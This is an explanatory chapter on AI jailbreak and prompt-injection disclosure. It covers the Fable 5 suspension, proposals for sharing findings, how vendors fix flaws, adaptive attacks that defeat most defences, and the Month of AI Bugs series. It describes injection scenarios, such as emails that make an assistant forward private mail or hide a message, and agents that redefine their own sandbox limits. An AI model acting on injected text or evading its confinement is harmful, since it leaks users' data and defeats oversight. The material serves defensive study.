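In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process based on law and technical facts. This first statement did not mention the code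 demonstrating an exploit, which Anthropic described on 30 June.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now heads Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her. She concluded that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests (quoted in Willison, 2026). She thought Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. On Sunday, 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

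A request's defensive purpose doesn't show that the answer is safe, since a criminal can also ask a model to find bugs. Moussouris's point is stronger as an objection to blocking the answer, because that would hurt defenders too.

Other critics questioned the legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable 5's users only send prompts and receive answers, without ever seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The Commerce Department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

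The department could reply that access transfers some of the technology, because users can train a competing model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer a controlled release.

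The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter of 18 June asking Commerce for its legal authority, its technical evaluation and the facts behind the claimed military risk. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

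Reuters also noted that relations between Anthropic and the administration had already broken down. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Critics therefore have reason to suspect retaliation, but this history doesn't prove that the dispute influenced the directive.

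#### The tests, the new classifier and the return

Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also asked eight models to produce the single exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

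These tests are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. To learn whether it could unlock Fable 5's more advanced abilities, testers would have to try it on targets too hard for the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion and has published no full account of such a test.

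Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

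When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the user might still get much the same result. Passing the request on makes sense if the purpose is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8, but it would make little sense if the vulnerabilities in the report were dangerous in themselves.

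Commerce restored access in stages, first allowing a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of organisations at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days by Spencer Fane's count. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement to deploy the models with new safeguards against jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

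Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's testers thought well of the safeguards that had led it to impose the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to provide a common measure for future disputes.

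#### A different response to GPT-5.6

According to *Policy Pulse*, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during private testing before its public release, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks that involved finding flaws and developing exploits. The White House approved the wider release on 8 July. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day and disclosed the findings in its system card, the model's published safety documentation.

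*Policy Pulse* describes these jailbreaks as arguably worse than the one that took Fable 5 offline, since they were universal and covered more than identifying vulnerabilities. But the cases differ in ways that could justify different treatment. The institute had access that ordinary attackers lack, and OpenAI knew about the findings before the public could use the model. At the government's request, OpenAI had also limited the model to a small group of partners since 26 June. OpenAI's system card is an example of partial publication, because it disclosed the weakness but not the technique.

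### Sharing findings between vendors and with governments

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks. Its terms are much closer to coordinated disclosure than those of Anthropic's biological programme. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the more open terms to government pressure, since biological jailbreaks are also dangerous but still fall under the stricter programme.

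Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already exchange findings directly under an information-sharing agreement the Forum arranged. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. An outside researcher can't tell whether a report she sends to one member will reach the others.

#### Proposals for a shared channel

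*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system in which researchers would file standardised reports of AI flaws, companies would accept a wide range of them under a safe harbour, and a shared infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone it might affect. This system would cover more than the usual security advisory, because a "flaw" can include bias or unreliable behaviour as well as an attack. It would include problems that bounty programmes ignore, but whoever coordinates the reports would need staff who could judge very different kinds.

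Part of such an infrastructure now exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. This means researchers don't have to find a contact at every company. But the tool can't make companies respond, and most of the vendors CERT/CC contacted in 2025 did not give CERT/CC a statement.

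Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse with more authority and money. It would accept reports all year, check researchers' identities, and grade each jailbreak by a rubric written with all the leading developers. It would notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund the developers support, and report how long each company took to fix its model.

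Simultaneous notice could have changed the Fable 5 case, because the government would have received a severity assessment along with the report, and Anthropic would have had an agreed period to respond. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for all the leading models, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would have to store the prompts securely and limit access to them. If developers funded it, it would also need protection from companies that threatened to withdraw after an embarrassing report.

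CNAS proposes giving the task to the US government, through a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials and developers would meet monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry and authorise any public disclosure. They would judge how many subjects the jailbreak covers, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous its results are and how widely available it is. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks or a suspension.

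Such a process could have tested the weaker models before, rather than after, the government decided to act against Fable 5. CNAS acknowledges that the process would only inform decisions, so a minister could still order a suspension against the staff's advice. Foreign vendors and researchers might also hesitate to send working jailbreaks to an American intelligence agency, which could use them.

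*From bugs to bypasses* (2025), by Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute, examines how vendors could adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards and discusses programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around them. It offers guidance to developers but does not create a national body that would receive jailbreaks from researchers and distribute them.

#### The clearinghouse in the US executive order

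Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, instructed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The order came a week before Fable 5's release, so it was not a response to that case. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, validation and repair of vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. These are mainly flaws in ordinary software, including the many that AI tools now find. The clearinghouse's task doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks of AI models, although Anthropic mentioned its participation alongside a promise to share significant jailbreaks with the government.

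The deadline passed in early July. That month, *Policy Pulse* described the clearinghouse as still being built and quoted HackerOne's Ilona Cohen, who warned that it might collect information and hold meetings but stall "when it gets to the hard part". She argued that AI tools already find flaws faster than anyone can act on them. A clearinghouse that only forwarded reports would add to the backlog.

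The main arrangements differ in status and in what they cover:

| Arrangement | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Operating since 1988 | Software flaws and some jailbreaks that affect several vendors |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In place | Information shared among member companies |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 channel | Opened in mid-2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of one model |
| FLARE-AI | Released in July 2026, at an early stage | AI flaws sent on to CERT/CC |
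| US clearinghouse | Ordered in June 2026, still being built that July | Vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure |
| CAISI and NSA process | Proposed by CNAS | Jailbreaks of any developer's model |
| Independent clearinghouse | Proposed by Gleave and Barton-Cooper | Jailbreaks, with grading, embargoes and payment |
| Shared flaw reporting | Proposed by Longpre and colleagues | AI flaws in general, including bias |

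#### Legal deadlines for notification

Most of these schemes are voluntary for companies, but legislators have begun to set deadlines. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, with successive deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law signed on 6 July will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A researcher's private jailbreak report will trigger the Illinois deadlines only if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

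## What it means to fix a finding

The maker of the email assistant may close the report of the forwarding flaw as "fixed", but vendors use that word for four different changes. The company may have blocked the exact email in the report, or the technique behind it. It may have stopped the assistant from sending mail to strangers, even when an injection succeeds. Or it may only have added a way to detect such messages after they are sent.

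### Four changes that vendors call a fix

The fastest fix is to block the reported input. The company adds the researcher's wording to a list, and the application discards any message that contains it. Staff verify the block by sending the reported input again. The block fails as soon as an attacker rewords the input, so its main use is to stop people copying a published prompt while staff work on a better fix.

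To block the technique, the company trains the model or a classifier on many versions of the attack, so that it also resists new wordings. To verify this, staff need fresh variants that nobody used in building the fix, because resending the original email tests only one wording. The result is a rate, such as the 99% that Anthropic reported for the classifier it added to Fable 5. The fix fails if an attacker finds a variant unlike the training examples or switches to another technique.

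The company can also leave the manipulation unfixed and limit what a manipulated model can do. The injected email may still fool the model, but the application refuses to send mail to an unknown address. Staff can verify this without tricking the model, by issuing the forbidden command themselves, as a hijacked model would, and checking that the application refuses it. The fix fails if the data can leave by another route. The Grok leak, for example, reappeared in a separate app after xAI had restricted it in the first.

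Detecting misuse afterwards means recording what the assistant does and raising an alarm when its actions look wrong. Staff test this by staging an attack with invented data and timing how long the alarm takes. Detection can limit an attack that is still spreading, but it can't recall a confidential message that has already been sent.

A researcher who resends her original attack email often can't tell what the vendor changed. The email would stop working whether the vendor blocked its wording, successfully trained the model to resist it or removed a permission it relied on.

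### Further training

In further training, the developer gives the model tasks that contain attacks and rewards it for completing the tasks without obeying the attacks. For the email assistant, these could be thousands of inboxes with injected messages. If the assistant's maker rents the model from another company, it may not be able to do this training itself and would have to pass the report to that company and wait.

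How well a model trained on attacks resists new ones depends heavily on where the training attacks come from. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested three defences whose developers had trained models on attacks prepared in advance. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks, but 96% when the attacker could adapt. Likewise, in earlier research on image classifiers, the only training that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks against the model while it was learning.

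Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and a defender earns one when it resists and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

To check that GPT-5.6 had not just memorised attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded several datasets and all agentic coding from its training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that it had also resisted every attack in a collection written by human competitors. They still describe robustness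 as "far from solved".

Training a model to resist an attack makes the attack succeed less often but doesn't eliminate the vulnerability. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that no model is completely immune and said it aims to make attacks harder and costlier. Training can also go too far and make the assistant refuse its owner's legitimate requests.

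### Safety classifiers and the safety margin

Getting the main model to answer a request it would normally refuse does not disable the separate safety classifier, as an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek in a dispute over an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful) and blocks every request at or above a threshold. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. In this invented example, three possible thresholds give these results:

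| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 95 | 400 |
| 30 | 99 | 1,500 |

A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, because their scores overlap. An engineer asking how to repair a flaw may use much the same words as a criminal asking how to exploit it. The tradeoff also worsens as the threshold falls. Moving it from 80 to 50 blocks about 23 more harmless requests for every extra harmful one, while moving it from 50 to 30 blocks 275 for every extra harmful one.

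Suppose most requests that a classifier scores under 50 are harmless. Setting the threshold at 30 then creates a safety margin of 20 points. Anthropic used this kind of margin for Fable 5. It helps against jailbreaks because disguising a harmful request may lower its score only partly. A disguise that lowers the score from 60 to 40 would get past a threshold of 50 but not one of 30. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score from 35 to 25 would get past the lower threshold, but the answer would probably be harmless. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in this minor category.

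Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and cut these diversions by about 85%. In the invented example, a cut of that size would reduce the 1,500 blocked harmless requests to 225. A looser threshold could achieve the same cut by letting more harmful requests through, so Anthropic checked that harmful and dual-use research questions would still "generally trigger" the classifier. The announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot judge how much the change reduced protection, if at all.

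The maker of the email assistant could run a classifier over every incoming message, but injections are hard to recognise by their wording, and false alarms would remove genuine messages. If the owner receives 200 messages a day and the classifier wrongly removes 1% of them, the summary will omit two genuine messages every day, one of which might be a complaint.

### Narrower permissions and confirmation

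The assistant's maker has the most control over what the assistant may do. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that constrain the system's actions. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't forward the owner's mail, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is handling the stranger's message.

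Meta's "Rule of two", which Fogel discussed in the talk Poireault reported, allows an agent at most two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta in a session without human approval. The assistant could read private mail and strangers' messages in a session that cannot send anything, and send mail in another session that contains only the owner's own text. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete. He also described attacks in which an agent's output redefined the limits of its own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. An agent therefore must not be able to change the settings that confine it.

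If the owner wants the assistant to answer messages, the company can require his confirmation before each reply goes out. The application should generate the confirmation screen and show the real recipient and text, because a hijacked model could misdescribe them. Confirmation can make a flaw less severe. Constantin reports that a security firm rated one weakness in Claude for Chrome as high severity by default, but critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking. Confirmation can also fail. The GhostApproval flaw misled programmers about what they were approving, and an owner who approves forty harmless messages a day may approve a harmful one without reading it.

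Restricting a model's permissions does little against a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful. The closest equivalent is to withhold the ability needed to give that answer, as Anthropic does when it sends a biology question blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

### Monitoring

The owner of an email assistant would struggle to notice an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that included a very similar product. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains an injection. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. To succeed, competitors also had to keep any sign of the manipulation out of the assistant's final answer. The assistant's actions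 would appear in its log, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring. David C advises developers to record enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker usually needs several tries to refine an attack. Fogel wants monitoring that works as fast as the agents do and can stop them automatically. He also recommends short-lived credentials, which would limit how long a hijacked agent could use its access.

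An alarm can reduce the damage from a mass attack. If an injected email hijacks 2% of the assistants it reaches, blocking it after 1,000 deliveries instead of 10,000 cuts the expected number of hijacked assistants from 200 to 20. The owners of those 20 have still lost their data, and an attack aimed at a single person may never produce a pattern to detect. Full logs also create a second copy of everyone's private mail, which the company has to protect.

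### Retesting and old flaws that return

A fix can stop working when the developer updates the model, rewrites the system prompt, adds a tool or loosens a classifier. Software teams guard against this with regression tests, which they run after every change to check that old failures haven't returned. These tests work well for a permission check, because the application should refuse the forbidden command every time, and if the command goes through even once, the fix has failed.

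Tests of a model need a baseline instead. Suppose the company keeps 500 old attacks and tries each one ten times before every release. If its fixes have reduced the average success rate to 1%, it should expect about 50 successes in the 5,000 trials even when nothing has changed. A count of 55 would mean little, while 90 would be strong evidence that resistance had fallen. Staff also need to look at each attack separately, because one that went from no successes to ten out of ten would raise the total only from about 50 to 60.

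Testing the layers separately can reveal a weakness that another layer hides. A chart in Anthropic's announcement of its browser agent's wider launch shows test results for the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. If a company tests only the complete product, a strict classifier may hide the fact that an update has made the model easier to fool. The old flaw would then return when the company loosened the classifier to reduce false alarms.

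Testing a defence against old attacks can't show whether it will stop new ones. Google therefore describes its protection of Gemini in Workspace, its office software, as a continuous process in which people and programs search for new attacks and the company updates its defences in response.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack likely to work, using automated search, a trained attacking model or mathematical optimisation. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. The success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

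One prompt-based defence marked which text the model should trust, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Another defence, MELON, used a hidden second run of the model to detect injections. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of that check and 95% with it, so keeping the check secret helped only a little. On a selected subset of scenarios, the human competitors together succeeded in every scenario, and the automated search succeeded in 69%.

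Those attackers had large computing budgets, and against filters they could also see how confident the filter was. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether an attempt had succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. Even so, it often did far better than the fixed attack. These are some of the success rates on an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

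| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Nasr and colleagues had measured a 71% attack success rate against PIGuard. The two tests used different set-ups, but their results for the same filter (0%, 28% and 71%) show that a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

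The defences also made agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. DRIFT lowered the completion rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict actions, lowered completion rates by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

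The attack's success also depended on how specific the user's request was. Ma and colleagues compared fully specified requests, such as a change to a stated address, with open-ended ones that let outside text determine the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When the user has asked the agent to take its tasks from a document, an injected task can look like ordinary content. Owners of email assistants could reduce this risk by making narrower requests, but many of them bought the assistant so that they wouldn't have to specify every step.

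### What current models withstand

Models have become much harder to fool. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the competitors showed no sign of running out of attacks.

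Newer models did better on similar tests. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a rerun of the competition's scenarios, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

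The browser result is impressive but doesn't prove that the problem is solved. If attacks could succeed in 2% of such scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about 7% of the time. The result also depends on the safeguards in use. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments before safeguards, and warns against comparing that figure with another vendor's score on known attacks.

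In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a much harder test. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used 16 cooperating AI agents as the attacker and gave them up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it made the model take a specified action unrelated to the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attacking agents, the models resisted in these shares of scenarios:

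| Model under attack | First 150 tries | All 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions so that a model couldn't pass just by detecting harmful commands. This makes the test a good measure of whether a model separates instructions from data, but the same models might resist harmful commands more often. The researchers also switched off every defence outside the Gemini models and gave the attacking agents partial scores for near misses, which a real attacker wouldn't get. The results therefore don't predict how often attacks on Google's products succeed.

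How well a model resists attacks depends partly on the model the attacker uses. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 tries in 73% of scenarios when the attacker also ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 34% when the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A fix that passes its tests in June may therefore fail in November because attackers have better models, and regression tests with old attacks would not reveal it.

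### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C's doubts about a complete fix rest on how language models work. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned a similar argument into a proof. Suppose a detector examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to decide whether it came from the developer or a stranger. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

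Error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The stranger's text also enters the same computation that selects the model's actions. There are infinitely many ways to encode a message, and no finite amount of training can certify the model's behaviour for all of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

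The proof is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. In a standard model, the initial representations of developers' and strangers' text certainly overlap, because both groups use many of the same words. The proof assumes that the representations also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model combines words into meaning. It then rules out a guarantee that irrelevant changes in how someone encodes a message will never affect the model's decisions. A model with that guarantee could still obey a stranger's plainly worded command. A developer could also reduce successful attacks to one in a million without contradicting the theorem.

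Whether a one-in-a-million attack success rate is good enough depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each success. It would be ample for a tool that summarizes newsletters, but it could mean several thefts a day for an agent that reads millions of strangers' messages daily and can empty bank accounts. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model.

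The strongest argument for designs that limit harm is that their protection can be independent of how persuasive the attacker is. The proof does not apply if a mechanism outside the model authorises the model's actions. ROPE, for example, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payment recipient only if it can trace the detail to the user. In the email assistant, an address that appears only in a stranger's message would fail that check, however well the message was written and however many times the attacker tried.

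Experiments support this argument, with some reservations. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks on agents protected by Progent, DRIFT or ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time, even for open-ended requests. *AutoDojo* covers mostly small or older models, so the difference between designs is more informative than the exact rates. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways of protecting secrets against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked answers before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. But code can recognise a fixed secret more easily than a private message the model has paraphrased.

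The effectiveness of a rule outside the model also depends on who or what writes it. Progent uses a language model to write its policy, and attackers can try to manipulate that model. Its developers attacked this component and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an independent test of the same weakness by LaunchSafe Research. A person could write the policy instead, but would have to anticipate users' legitimate requests. For example, if the owner tells the assistant to reply to whoever wrote about the invoice, the assistant has to take the address from an incoming message, and a rule against doing so would block the reply.

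For the forwarding flaw, the maker of the email assistant should therefore start with permissions, and use training and classifiers to reduce how often the model is fooled. Monitoring can catch some of the remaining failures. Together, these measures can almost completely fix the problem of mail sent to strangers. They can't do the same for the complaint missing from a summary, because every summary leaves things out and permissions can't block only the bad omissions.

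## When many findings arrive at once

Suppose the maker of the email assistant receives twelve reports in one week. If one researcher sent them all and each describes a different flaw, they form a batch, which means many findings that one person or team reports or publishes within a short time. This batch may need twelve repairs. If twelve unconnected people each reported that the assistant forwards private mail, the reports are duplicates and need only one repair.

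### Why one idea works on many products

Prompt hacking findings often arrive in batches because the products are so alike. A typical coding agent combines a model from one of a few developers with a widely used code editor, a way to run commands and connections to outside services. A researcher who finds a weakness in one agent can try the same idea on its competitors with little extra work.

Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in six months of testing AI coding tools, with some in every major tool he tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*. Resilient Cyber, which interviewed him, counts 24 CVEs among them and traces the flaws to the basic editor the products share. In April 2026, OX Security traced four families of attack to one design decision in Anthropic's software kit for the Model Context Protocol, according to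 PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*.

AI browsers also share a design. An ordinary browser stops one website from reading what the user does on another, but an AI browser's agent has to work across sites for its owner, which weakens that separation. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company LayerX got a range of these browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. In August 2026 another company, Zenity, used one kind of attack against five AI browsers, and some vendors declined to fix the weakness, Callahan reported for the news site Forkast.

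### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had reported the Grok leaks the previous year, published findings almost daily on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had first had the idea more than two years earlier, when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT. In 2025 he spent months testing agents and privately reporting their flaws, much of it in his evenings and weekends. In his announcement, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he promised more than 20 posts and said that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities. The final list, in *Wrap Up*, has 29 entries.

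Rehberger wanted to warn users and put pressure on vendors. On the series' website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he called for faster triage and repair and said he would draw attention to companies that did not respond.

Some vendors fixed the flaws within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an injection that could make Anthropic's coding agent send secrets from a programmer's computer to an outsider. Anthropic rated it 7.1 on CVSS and released a fix in 11 days. Microsoft took about six weeks to fix a flaw in GitHub Copilot that could let an attacker run code on the programmer's computer. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* scores that flaw at 7.8.

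Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had trouble receiving a report. Rehberger wrote to an address he found on the project page of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. After some correspondence, AWS asked him to resubmit through HackerOne, where Amazon's AI products were not yet in scope. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, adding them took a few more days. He had less trouble with Kiro, AWS's AI code editor. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, he reported a flaw on the day the product came out, and AWS fixed it within three weeks.

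| Product and effect | Reported in 2025 | Fixed | Days | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, data leak | 26 May | 6 June | 11 | CVE-2025-55284 |
| Kiro, code execution | 15 July | 1 August | 17 | None |
| Amazon Q Developer, data leak | 5 July | 29 July | 24 | None |
| GitHub Copilot, code execution | 29 June | 12 August | 44 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Windsurf, several flaws | 30 May | Not before publication | – | None mentioned |
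| Devin, several flaws | 6 April | No reply about fixes after 120 days | – | None mentioned |

The AWS dates come from *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin AWS published on 7 October. Rehberger had complained in August that AWS patched the data leak quietly and seemed reluctant to warn customers or credit researchers. AWS did both in the bulletin, more than two months after the last fix.

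Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, acknowledged Rehberger's reports but then answered none of his questions. Its chief executive and core team had recently left. He published the flaws after almost three months in Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, but withheld the working text of the attacks. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also acknowledged his reports and then stopped responding.

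Simon Willison, who followed the series as it appeared, noted in the middle of the month that an alarming number of vendors had failed to fix their flaws in the 90 or 120 days they were given (*The Summer of Johann*, 2025). He thought this was mostly because a fix would make the tool much less useful. That is plausible for Devin, whose users want it to browse and run commands unattended. It is less convincing for Windsurf, because Rehberger proposed, among other fixes, asking the user before the agent contacted an untrusted website. It also wouldn't explain why a company doesn't answer its email.

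Windsurf responded to the publication by telling Rehberger that it would work on fixes, but it gave no date. The security company HiddenLayer (2025) reported a similar leak to Windsurf on 1 August, had heard nothing by 18 September, and published on 17 October.

### Sorting the 29 posts

A reader of the whole series, such as a company that uses several of these agents, has to decide what to deal with first. The table sorts the posts by vendor and effect. "Takeover" means an attacker can run code or control the agent remotely.

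| Vendor (product) | Data leak | Takeover | Invisible instructions | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer, Kiro) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Windsurf | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cognition (Devin) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Google (Jules) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sourcegraph (Amp) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic (Claude Code, a file tool) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
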